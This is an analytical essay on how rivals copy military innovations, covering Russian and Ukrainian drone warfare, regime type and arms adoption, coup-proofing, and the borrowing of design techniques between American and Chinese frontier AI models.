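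If jamming stops 70 of every 100 radio-controlled FPVs, 30 get through. Alexey Chadaev, whose firm makes the Russian Knyaz Vandal drone, claimed that its fiber-optic cable broke on only one or two of every ten launches. At that rate 80 to 90 would get through, before allowing for gunfire, nets and pilot error. Chadaev had a product to promote, but even half that success rate, 40 to 45 per 100, would have been better than radio control.

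Accounts differ on when Russia started using fiber-optic drones. Andreika gives March 2024. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024) cites Russian sources who date the first combat use of one model, the Knyaz Vandal, to 13 August 2024, in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had just occupied. Kostiuk and colleagues say Russia increased production from November. All three may be right, since an army can try out a weapon months before one model becomes well known and longer before factories mass-produce it.

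It is less clear who had the idea for fibre-optic drones. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025) credits Russian engineers. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian drones, told the newspaper that from 2023 Russian commentators had wanted a breakthrough, beyond just matching Ukraine's drones. But Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukrainians had experimented with fibre optics since 2022 and struggled to expand production, and that the Russians then saw the technology and produced it at larger scale. On that account, Russia copied a Ukrainian experiment, and Ukraine later copied Russia's success. *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, adds that Kyiv did not at first think the drones were necessary.

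Ukraine supplied its troops in Kursk along a single road, which Russian fibre-optic drones could attack freely. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) reports that Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. That month a Ukrainian commander estimated that only about one in ten of the country's drone units used fibre optics effectively, and in July The Moscow Times (2025) still described Ukraine as outpaced. According to Sutea, Ukraine adopted fibre-optic drones on a large scale around the middle of the year. Within months it had approved more than 80 of its own designs, and by February 2026 it had one with a range of about 40 km.

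### Drones that aim themselves

From 2023 both sides also worked on software that locks onto a target in the camera image, so that the drone can finish its attack after jamming cuts off the pilot. They seem to have arrived at this idea independently, since both were losing drones to jamming and had access to the same commercial processors.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian technicians found no equipment in the drone that would have let an operator control it. Of the 705 AI-related components that CSIS traced in Russian drones, more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States and less than 9% from Chinese companies.

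Autonomy has also weakened Ukraine's defences against long-range drones. *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that jamming over Kyiv blocks drones that rely on GPS or radio but not autonomous ones.

### Long-range drones and interceptors

Russia copied its main long-range drone from Iran, not Ukraine. It received its first Iranian Shaheds in August 2022 and was using them by September, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. In early 2023 it agreed to pay $1.75 billion for 6,000 drones and a factory in Tatarstan, which began production that May. Russia was using up its missiles, and a Shahed cost about $35,000, compared with about $1 million for a Kalibr cruise missile. Ukraine built its own long-range drones because its allies gave it few missiles that could reach deep into Russia.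 Both countries turned to cheap drones because they lacked missiles, so the similarity of their weapons is weaker evidence of copying than it seems.

Fibre-optic and autonomous drones made jamming less useful, so Ukraine turned to interceptors, small drones that destroy other drones in flight. The charity Come Back Alive helped units develop them, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), a study of Ukrainian data, found that interceptors had been shown to work in 2025 but began to work at scale only in 2026. They flew nearly 55% more missions in March than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones.

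Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine at first stopped only 50 to 60% of these, but by early December its General Staff reported stopping 77.4% (Muchitsch, *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, 2026). Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) warned in October that the Starlink disruptions threatened this progress. All these figures come from Ukraine, which has reason to present its defences as effective.

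Russia offset Ukraine's interceptors with faster, jet-powered drones, but it also copied the interceptors. Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Using Upyr-PVO Drones to Intercept Ukrainian Long-Range UAVs* (2026), a Ukrainian report of 19 November, describes the first combat use of a Russian model against a mass attack by long-range drones.

### Separate branches and elite units

Ukraine launched a separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in June 2024. Russia's defence ministry announced its own in December and formed a first regiment, with 41 FPV strike units, in January 2025. The branch was formally established in November 2025, "essentially following Ukraine's blueprint", according to a Ukrainian analyst quoted in Razomua.media's *Why Ukraine's Advantage in Long-Range Drones Is Melting Away*. The article mistakes a well-known Russian unit, Rubikon, for a Ukrainian one, so its comparisons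 need caution, but the order of events is consistent with Russia copying Ukraine.

Rubikon began in October 2024, when Belousov ordered a new drone centre to form five detachments to fight in Ukraine. Its crews hunt Ukrainian drone pilots as well as vehicles. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, says in *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (2025) that Ukraine's small, semi-autonomous units did very well while Russia had no advanced drone operation. He thinks Kyiv now needs a clear, centralised plan to counter Rubikon. On this point, Ukraine could learn from Russia's organisation.

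A new branch also needs pilots, and a Ukrainian analyst told the Kyiv Independent in 2026 that Russia had recruited only 16% of the students it wanted for its drone forces over four months. In the same report Rob Lee, an American analyst, said that Russia had closed the gap with Ukraine for a while in 2025 but had probably never overtaken it.

### Measuring the delay

| Innovation | First at scale | The other side follows | Delay | Source of the dates |
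|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV attack drones | Ukraine, August 2023 | Russia, January to April 2024 | 5 to 8 months | Andreika, using both armies' material |
| Jammers for single vehicles | Ukraine, by mid-2023 | Russia, October 2023 | At least 4 months | Andreika, using Russian manuals |
| Fibre-optic control | Russia, August 2024 | Ukraine, February to mid-2025 | 6 to 10 months | Kyiv Independent (Ukrainian) and Sutea |
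| Interceptors against long-range drones | Ukraine, March 2026 | Russia, November 2026 | About 8 months | Harasym and colleagues and Militarnyi (both Ukrainian) |
| Separate drone branch | Ukraine, June 2024 | Russia, November 2025 | 17 months | Announcements by both governments |

These delays depend on which events count as the start and the finish. Russia's delay is about a year if counted from the first Ukrainian FPV strikes in early 2023, and so is Ukraine's if counted from Russia's first fibre-optic drones in March 2024. The interceptor figure compares Ukraine's wide use with Russia's first use of one model, so Russia's wide use will come later. For equipment, the delay can fairly be summarised as roughly half a year to a year. Copying the drone branch took longer, although Russia announced its version only six months after Ukraine's began work.

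Some published figures are much shorter, but they mostly measure the time it takes to counter a weapon, which may only require new software, rather than the time it takes to copy one. The journalist David Axe, writing for CEPA, cites Bendett's estimate that the two sides develop new drones and new defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. Ukraine did not need to copy anything, for example, when Russian armoured vehicles advanced in autumn 2025 under thick fog that blinded ordinary cameras. It fitted many more drones with thermal cameras, and Russian gains fell from about 27 square miles a day at the start of December to four by the end of the year.

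How long an innovation stays useful probably influences what the two sides copy. A frequency setting that works for two weeks is out of date before a rival can adopt it, but fibre-optic drones were still useful after a year because the main defences against them were physical, such as nets and shotguns. The lasting similarities are therefore in technology that is hard to counter.

### Production and losses

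The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and that by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. It calls this a 900% increase, but its figures imply a 900-fold increase. Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that Ukraine made over two million FPV drones in 2024, or more than 170,000 a month. Andreika puts the output of Russian civilian makers at up to 40,000 a month at about that time. The Russian figure may include only firms in a ministry programme, so comparing the two does not establish that Ukraine was outproducing Russia four to one.

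Citing a Ukrainian drone commander, Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and 70 to 80% in 2025. Re: Russia (2025), a Russian analysis site, cites estimates from RUSI and others that drones cause up to 70% of Russian losses of men and equipment. These estimates agree, but they may share Ukrainian sources.

### Volunteers, catalogues and ministries

Ukraine relied on many small makers from the start. A state agency, Brave1, links more than 2,000 start-ups and small firms to grants and military buyers, and charities raise money and train pilots. Units buy or modify drones themselves and report faults directly to the manufacturer. The officer Laichter and Moroziuk interviewed expects his soldiers to identify unfamiliar signals, devise countermeasures on their own and share what works with other units.

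This has been quick, but by 2025 it had produced "a zoo of incompatible systems", according to The Strategist, the commentary site of an Australian research institute. The government can also afford only about a third of what its factories could make.

Russia's army was slower than Ukraine's to start using small drones. But by early 2023 it had built a system for collecting combat lessons that involved factories, universities and soldiers of all ranks, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia adapts military strategy, posing new challenges for Ukraine and Western allies*, which summarises an article in *Foreign Affairs*. The Carnegie Endowment found that Russia greatly expanded its use of drones and jamming in 2023. According to CSIS, Russian civilian engineers and volunteers build new drone models in garages, and the state then pays to standardise and mass-produce the ones that succeed in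 combat. It also describes private drone schools that teach pilots to use these models and pass the pilots' complaints to the engineers.

The two countries' methods have grown more alike in some ways. Russia now relies on volunteer inventors, as Ukraine does, and by the end of 2024 its General Staff had published a catalogue of 58 FPV types that front-line units could order for themselves. Ukraine has set up a central branch and faces calls for more central planning. *Exploring military UAV innovation strategies* (Chen, 2026) contrasts Ukraine's "civilian-driven" innovation with "state-led" innovation, for which its example is the United States. Russia fits neither description well, because civilians invent the drones and the state scales them up.

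Command has changed less. CSIS's *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid* argues that Russian military institutions reward loyalty over competence and treat initiative as a threat, while the *Foreign Affairs* article says that junior commanders are gaining more say in planning. Both could be true if Russia tolerates initiative more readily in workshops than in battle. The two countries also still organise jamming differently. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a centralised Russian system of powerful jammers and a looser Ukrainian one that concentrates on the front and is poorly coordinated.

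An army can copy a practice without controlling the technology it depends on, as Russia did with Starlink. Ukrainian units relied on Starlink from early in the war, and Russian units began using it illicitly for front-line communications and drones. Western analysts and Ukrainian intelligence had pointed out the danger of this dependence for years before SpaceX cut the Russians off in February 2026. Russia had not built a comparable satellite network. Ukraine also depends on SpaceX, but it uses Starlink with the company's consent.

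### An easy case for copying

Russia and Ukraine have nearly ideal conditions for copying each other. Ukraine is fighting for its survival, and Russia's leaders have staked a great deal on the war. Both armies descend from the Soviet one, many of their officers can read each other's manuals, and drone crews post footage of their attacks online. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* reports that either side can reproduce captured hardware in weeks, although both encrypt their software. FPV drones are also cheap and small units can adopt them, so they should spread quickly regardless of who is fighting.

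The speed of copying here is therefore weak evidence about rivals at peace, who see little of each other's equipment and can wait. The cases where a side was slower to copy deserve more weight, because they occurred even in wartime. When Ukraine gained an advantage, Russia usually looked for a counter first, such as truck-mounted jammers against the Mavics or jet drones against interceptors, and then copied the weapon too. Ukraine hung nets over its roads to stop fibre-optic drones while its factories learned to make them. Neither side refused for long to copy a weapon of proven value. The closest either came was Kyiv's early doubt about fibre-optic drones, which lasted less than a year.

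*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper about economic competition and AI, cites the war as confirmation that one side's deployment forces the other to follow, and calls it "a conservative lower bound" on how hard AI will be to govern. The drone war fits the prediction that rivals match each other. But it cannot serve as a lower bound for countries at peace, because countries at war have far stronger reasons to match each other's weapons and far weaker reasons to agree on limits.

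### Lessons beyond Russia and Ukraine

Other countries are learning from both armies. *Adaptation War* (2025), by the American technology-policy group SCSP, describes a bloc of American adversaries in which any lesson one member learns is available to all. *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), a US Army paper from T2COM, names China, Iran and North Korea as states studying both sides' AI-enabled weapons. North Korean troops encountered FPVs while fighting for Russia, and their government then began mass-producing them with Russian help. Serbia, which is not at war, adopted a home-made FPV in 2024. The Lebanese armed group Hezbollah was taking up fibre-optic drones by April 2026, according to RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026).

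Some of this spread has other causes. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institute, lists Mexico among the places where methods developed in this war have appeared. But Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion. Press reports allege that cartel members have since gone to Ukraine for training, but the cartels were already using cheap drones.

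The United States shows more clearly how much the danger matters. It is rich, has close ties to Ukraine's army and is developing its own version of the Shahed. Yet Axe found that the US Army was buying its first heavy bomber drones only around the start of 2026, almost four years after Ukrainians had hurriedly built theirs. A lack of money or information cannot explain a delay that long. Peacetime purchasing rules are part of the reason, but Russia and Ukraine also had slow purchasing systems until losses at the front pushed both countries to bypass them.

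## Does it matter whether a state is a democracy or a dictatorship?

Ukraine and Russia have copied each other's drones within months, although Ukraine elects its presidents and Vladimir Putin has dominated Russia since 2000. This doesn't show that regime type is irrelevant, because a major war might push almost any government to copy. The three South American republics were too alike to show whether it matters. To find out, researchers need to compare many countries with many kinds of government.

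Democracies and dictatorships could differ in whether they adopt a new weapon or practice, which parts of it they adopt, or how well their version works. Records of arms purchases help answer only the first question. The other two require evidence from inside armies and from wars.

### Two centuries of new weapons

*Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records when nearly every independent state between 1816 and 2023 adopted each of 29 weapons, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone. It measures speed by the adoption lag, the number of years between a weapon's first adoption anywhere and its adoption by a particular country. France was the first to adopt field guns that absorb their own recoil, in 1898, and Germany followed in 1904, so its lag was six years.

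Hariri and Wingender found no clear difference in how quickly democracies and other states adopted new weapons, once they accounted for other differences between countries. Before any adjustment, democracies adopted them about four and a half years sooner, but they were also richer and closer to Western Europe, where many of the weapons originated. Allowing for wealth, material power, war and neighbours' choices cut the lead to just over a year, which could be due to chance. The lead disappeared when they also allowed for lasting differences between countries. The margin of error still runs from about three years slower to almost three years faster, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

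In that last comparison, states adopted a weapon about two and a half years sooner if they were at war within ten years of its introduction, and about three years sooner if a neighbour adopted it within the same period. Both results fit neorealism, but a state may have acquired the weapon before its war began, and neighbours may have bought from the same supplier, as Chile and Argentina did from Krupp. The calculation also leaves out states that never adopted a weapon, so it measures how quickly states adopted, not whether they did.

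Weapons can also affect regime type. Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, found that weapons useful for repression spread faster than economic development and helped autocrats avoid democratisation. In data running to 2023, a new protest movement raised the chance of democratisation within a year by about 15 percentage points in poorly armed autocracies but had little effect in well-armed ones. Some dictators may therefore buy modern weapons because they fear their own people, and researchers who see only the purchases could mistake this for a response to a foreign rival.

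Conscription may have had the opposite effect. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski, whom Hariri and Wingender cite, argued that cheap rifles made mass conscription possible, which encouraged governments to extend political rights until tanks and aircraft made mass armies obsolete.

### Armed drones

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) compiled the first systematic data on which states acquired drones. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek them. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two.

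Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that democracies and autocracies have different reasons to want drones. *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century*, a handbook chapter, points out that drones remove the risk to pilots, which makes democracies in particular more willing to attack suspected militants. It adds that drones can help authoritarian governments control their own populations. Sauer and Schornig argue in *Killer Drones* that the interests and norms that supposedly make democracies peaceful also attract them to unmanned weapons, which could make them more warlike.

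Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone*, found that regime type had no significant effect on which states pursued or obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2010, but that non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both from 2011 to 2019. ThePrint's *China has become a major exporter of armed drones* reports that after China began exporting armed drones, non-democracies were over four times as likely as democracies to pursue them. According to Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a reprint of an article by the same three authors, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely to acquire them.

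The lack of an effect before 2011 is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones by then. The earlier study's comparison of democracies with all other states may also hide the pattern, because it groups eager autocracies with less interested mixed regimes.

The later gap probably reflects who was willing to sell drones more than who wanted them. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement, the United States seldom exports systems that can carry more than 500 kg farther than 300 km. The agreement covered drones because drones then mostly flew one-way missions, as missiles do. China is not a member and claims its export models fall just below the limits. Between 2011 and 2019, 18 more countries obtained armed drones. Eleven bought from China, and nine of those were non-democracies. The United States exported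 armed drones only to France.

"Countries that wanted armed drones only had one choice: China," Justin Bronk of RUSI said in Binder's *The Drone Dealer* (2021). China's customers included Iraq, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, all of which fly American fighter jets. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) rates American armed drones as more technologically advanced than the Chinese ones that dominate the market. Since these governments already bought American aircraft, their choice of less advanced Chinese drones suggests that they could not get American ones.

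Demand may have changed as well. The Arab uprisings began around the start of 2011, and Iraq and Egypt were soon fighting insurgents at home. The sellers' terms also mattered. From 2015 the United States required buyers not to use its drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, said China does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies". A ruler who planned to use drones against domestic opponents therefore had a reason to prefer China. Democracies could have bought Chinese drones too, but only two did, perhaps because many were American allies or distrusted Beijing.

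If supply caused the gap, the gap should shrink as other sellers enter the market. In July 2020 the United States relaxed its interpretation of the 1987 agreement for drones that fly slower than 800 km/h. Feldstein's *How Global Demand for Military Drones is Transforming International Security and Geopolitics* (2023) argues that Iran, Israel and Türkiye were driving the spread of exports. Türkiye sold armed drones to Poland, a democracy, in 2021. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* counts 16 states using drones in 2018 and 40 in 2023, so data that end in 2019 miss much of the spread.

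Armed drones are also an imperfect test of whether rivals copy each other. Nigeria used them against the Islamist group Boko Haram and Iraq used them against Islamic State, but neither group had an air force for those governments to match. Horowitz and colleagues also found that states seeking higher status were more likely to pursue armed drones, which fits the sociologists' view that governments acquire advanced weapons partly as symbols.

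### What rulers who fear their officers will not copy

A government can buy drones without changing its officer corps, but copying a rival's way of fighting is harder. Many rulers have more to fear from their own officers than from a foreign army, and they protect themselves by coup-proofing, or making it harder for officers to seize power. Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, argues that these measures can ruin an army. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, contrasts two ways of running an army.

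| | To defeat a foreign army | To prevent a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Officers rise on merit, and poor commanders lose their posts | Officers rise through loyalty, and success in battle can end a career |
| Training | Frequent, realistic exercises, including large ones | Few exercises, especially near the capital |
| Command | A single chain of command, with many decisions left to officers in the field | Decisions reserved for the top, overlapping chains of command and frequent transfers |
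| Information | Officers share what they know | Informers watch officers, who avoid talking to each other |

The skills that win battles also help officers carry out a coup. A general with loyal troops who can coordinate several units quickly could use them to seize the capital, and a military exercise gives plotters an excuse to move tanks and ammunition there. Talmadge argues that rulers usually guard against coups first because wars tend to leave time to adapt, while a ruler who underestimates a plot rarely gets a second chance. In the earlier worked example, this fear made a threatened ruler put off reform.

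Whether a state is a democracy or a dictatorship only partly determines how much it fears a coup. Talmadge predicts that fear from the strength of a regime's political institutions and its past conflicts with its officers. Personal dictators and military juntas should fear coups most. One-party states have established ways of sharing power and managing succession, so they should be nearly as safe as stable democracies and as free to build effective armies. Talmadge cites China's performance in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962 as examples. Weak democracies are also at risk, as Thailand's coups of 2006 and 2014 showed.

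Researchers can observe both indicators before they see how a regime treats its army, so Talmadge's theory is easier to test than one that infers a regime's fear from its behaviour. Regimes can still be hard to classify. The Soviet Union of 1937 to 1941, whose army is one of Talmadge's examples of coup-proofing, was a one-party state, but Stalin also ruled it as a personal dictator.

James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst who studied Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia, thought that rulers worried about coups would encourage technical skill, because well-trained officers understand how risky a coup is. Talmadge argues that such rulers usually discourage it. Both may be partly right, because Powell's *Leader Survival Strategies* (2017) notes that states often let their regular forces weaken while keeping well-armed, well-trained units to protect the regime. Those units are of little use elsewhere if the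 ruler is afraid to send them away. Powell found that, among authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011, heavy coup-proofing increased the likelihood of civil war only when the risk of a coup was high.

Fear of officers may also influence which weapons a ruler wants. PoliSciData's *Beyond Democracy vs Dictatorship* summarises a study which argues that personal dictators are especially attracted to nuclear weapons, partly because they face fewer constraints at home. Nuclear weapons also require little reorganisation, so they let a dictator deter foreign enemies without giving ordinary officers more skill or freedom. *Status inconsistency in non-democratic regimes and the import of major weapon systems* (Johnson and Shreve, 2023) argues that regime type affects how much of a country's arms imports consists of status symbols such as large ships and tanks.

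### North and South Vietnam

Talmadge compared North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975 because they were alike in many ways. Both were poor, rural, authoritarian states that had just emerged from French rule, and politicians interfered heavily in both armies. If anything, the South had more reason to build an effective army, because the North wanted to conquer it. The South also had American advisers and enough resources to train its troops.

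Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam's first president, escaped an assassination attempt in 1957 and a coup attempt in 1960 before officers overthrew and killed him in 1963. He sent orders straight from the palace to corps and division commanders, bypassing the general staff. Both he and Nguyen Van Thieu, a later president, kept the paratroopers, marines and rangers under separate commands so that loyal troops could oppose a rebellion by the others. Diem's secret party had so many informers on commanders' staffs that some generals hesitated to plan real operations. In the first half of 1969, under Thieu, 66% of the army's combat battalions did no training, and only 4% trained for a month or more.

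The North's one-party government faced almost no risk of a coup. It promoted and trained officers to fight a conventional war. The South's presidents accepted American weapons and money but blocked many of the practices that American advisers urged.

South Vietnam's 1st Division was an exception. It served near the northern border, where the enemy was close and Saigon was too far away for its officers to be much use in a coup. Talmadge finds that the division adopted practices much like those of the North Vietnamese army. Comparing the division with the rest of the southern army gives better evidence than comparing the two countries, because both served the same government.

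American protection also made reform less urgent for the South, since its army's failures tended to bring in more American troops. Much of the evidence comes from American advisers, who had reason to blame their allies for slow progress. Because the South was resisting an ally's model, the case shows what a frightened ruler will refuse rather than how rivals copy each other.

### Performance in war

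Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, found that across many interstate wars, states that coup-proofed their armies or gave them a large role at home were substantially less likely to win, even after allowing for regime type and material power. A dictator who trusts his officers may therefore copy a foreign army more successfully than an elected leader who fears a coup. Causation could partly run the other way, since a government that expects to lose a war has more reason to fear its officers.

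Democracies may still have a small advantage. Hariri and Wingender studied 103 wars between 1816 and 2007 and estimated that the country that started the war won 89% of the time if it had more advanced weapons than its target, and 50% if it had less advanced weapons. After adjusting for weapons, a democracy that attacked an autocracy was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to win than a country that attacked one with the same kind of government. That difference is only borderline significant. It would be larger without the adjustment, so better equipment probably explains some of democracies' apparent skill at war.

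A foreign threat can frighten a ruler into loosening control over the army. Saddam Hussein gave some Iraqi units more training and freedom after Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, and those units recaptured it in 1988. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that coups become less likely during prolonged conflict between states, which they attribute to war closing off many of the ways elites plot. If they are right, a ruler in a long war can reform the army with less fear of a coup.

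But rulers may not reform until the war has begun. Stalin purged the Soviet officer corps from 1937, when Nazi Germany was already rearming, and adopted more effective practices only as the war with Germany progressed. A neorealist would expect the German threat to have prompted reform before the invasion of 1941, because early reform would have done the most good.

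## How alike are American and Chinese frontier AI models, and why?

The United States is a democracy and China a one-party state, but companies in both countries build advanced AI models from much the same components. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Private companies develop most of these models, whereas governments ran the armies and bomber programmes that rivals copied in the past. A government that fears its rival can influence developers through chips, money and rules, but it does not choose their designs.

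The leading American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their best models closed and sell access to them. Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), have released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### What goes into a frontier model

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Almost every leading model is a version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer passes text through dozens of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

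Attention needs a lot of computation and memory for long texts. A text of n tokens has about n²/2 pairs to compare, so 1,000 tokens need about 500,000 comparisons and a million tokens need 500 billion. The model also has to store data on every earlier token. Developers therefore use variants that reduce these demands. Grouped-query attention shares the stored data between several parts of a layer, latent attention compresses it, sparse attention uses only selected tokens, and linear attention replaces the stored data with a summary of fixed size.

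A mixture of experts saves computation in the feed-forward step by dividing the network into many parts, called experts, and using a router to pick a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, so it can hold a lot of knowledge without running all its parameters for every token.

Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview showed how well reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length before answering.

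### Published designs side by side

In the table, active parameters are those that run for each token.

| Model | Country | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | China | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Qwen3 (largest) | China | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | China | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
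| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | United States | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Ergo (Amazon) | United States | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% |

All seven are mixtures of experts that use less than a tenth of their parameters for each token. R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, has the same design as V3 because DeepSeek made it by training V3 further.

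Some of the similarities are quite specific. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the model's latent attention as similar to DeepSeek V3's. According to *Ergo*, a summary by the software directory TrustList, Amazon's model has 256 experts, of which a router chooses 8 for each token, plus one shared expert that always runs. DeepSeek V3 had the same three numbers two years earlier. Amazon may well have started from DeepSeek's published design, although engineers like powers of two and might have chosen 256 and 8 anyway.

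The models differ most in attention. Qwen3 and gpt-oss use grouped-query attention, whereas DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 use latent attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes combining two compressed attention methods, which cuts the data the model must store for a million-token text to about 2% of what a common grouped-query design needs. Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and latent attention in the other 24.

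Nvidia's American model Nemotron 3 Ultra handles long texts differently. The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* describes it as a hybrid of attention and Mamba, another method that keeps a fixed-size summary. It has 48 Mamba layers and 12 attention layers, so attention makes up a fifth of the layers that read back through the text. In Kimi K3, latent attention makes up about a quarter, which is also the most common share among the 2026 models surveyed in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

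The designs do not divide neatly by country. The attention design of gpt-oss is closer to Qwen3's than to Nemotron's, and DeepSeek and Moonshot handle long texts differently. Designs may also have become more varied in detail. Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, recalls that Meta's early Llama models were a clean stack of repeated modules, and that developers have since added many kinds of attention and routed tokens along different paths in more parts of the network.

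This comparison cannot include the best American models. In 2023 OpenAI declined to reveal GPT-4's size or architecture, citing competition and safety. Google has said that several of its Gemini models are mixtures of experts, but has not published their full designs. The gpt-oss models reveal some of OpenAI's methods, but the company had good reason to leave out its most valuable ideas. The similarity is therefore well established for open-weight models but only probable at the frontier.

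### Who took what from whom

The optimizer Muon is one of the easiest techniques to trace through dated papers. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, and several collaborators introduced it in late 2024 while competing to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Most developers then used the optimizer AdamW, which adjusts each parameter according to its own recent history. Muon instead adjusts a whole table of parameters together. An ordinary update makes large changes in a few directions and very small ones in others, and Muon evens out these differences.

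It does this by repeating a short calculation. If s is the strength of the update in one direction, scaled so that the largest is 1, each round replaces s with

as + bs³ + cs⁵

With Jordan's values of a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two.

In February 2025 Moonshot published changes that made Muon work on larger models, and reported that it needed about half as much computing as AdamW. *Kimi K2* reports that Moonshot then added a fix for unstable training and used Muon to pre-train K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error. Arcee AI, an American start-up, also chose Muon for its largest open-weight model, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Moonshot, in China, had thus improved an American invention, and American developers were using it for large models by early 2026.

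DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 and credited both Jordan and Moonshot. The first eight rounds of its version use exactly the three coefficients given above. Other values would have worked, so the match is strong evidence of copying, much like the repair patch on the Soviet Tu-4. But DeepSeek also changed the method by adding two final rounds with different coefficients, which turn a strength of 0.7 into 0.97 and then 1.00. It left out Moonshot's stability fix because its attention design already prevented the instability.

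Other techniques have crossed the Pacific in both directions or passed between Chinese companies.

| Technique | Published by | Taken up by |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | DeepSeek, 2024 | Moonshot (Kimi K2) and AMD, an American chip maker |
| LatentMoE, which compresses what the experts process | Nvidia, December 2025 | Moonshot (Kimi K3) |
| Learned "attention sink", which lets part of a layer ignore the text | OpenAI (gpt-oss), August 2025, after academic work | DeepSeek V4 |
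| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot, October 2025 | The Chinese developer of GLM-5.3-Flash |

AMD reports in *Introducing Instella-MoE* that it used latent attention. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who keeps a gallery of model designs, judges the LatentMoE in Moonshot's K3 to be essentially the same as the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Ultra came out only about six weeks before K3, too little time to redesign and train a model of that size, but Nvidia had described the technique the previous December, so Moonshot had time to borrow it. Raschka adds that K3.1 Pro replaced K3's 24 latent-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse ones.

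Researchers at MIT and Nvidia published Gated DeltaNet in 2024. Alibaba used it in Qwen3-Next, and Moonshot then refined it into Kimi Delta Attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the model's developers adopted Moonshot's version because it scored 2 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics than Gated DeltaNet. They ran the comparison on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, a small fraction of K3's size.

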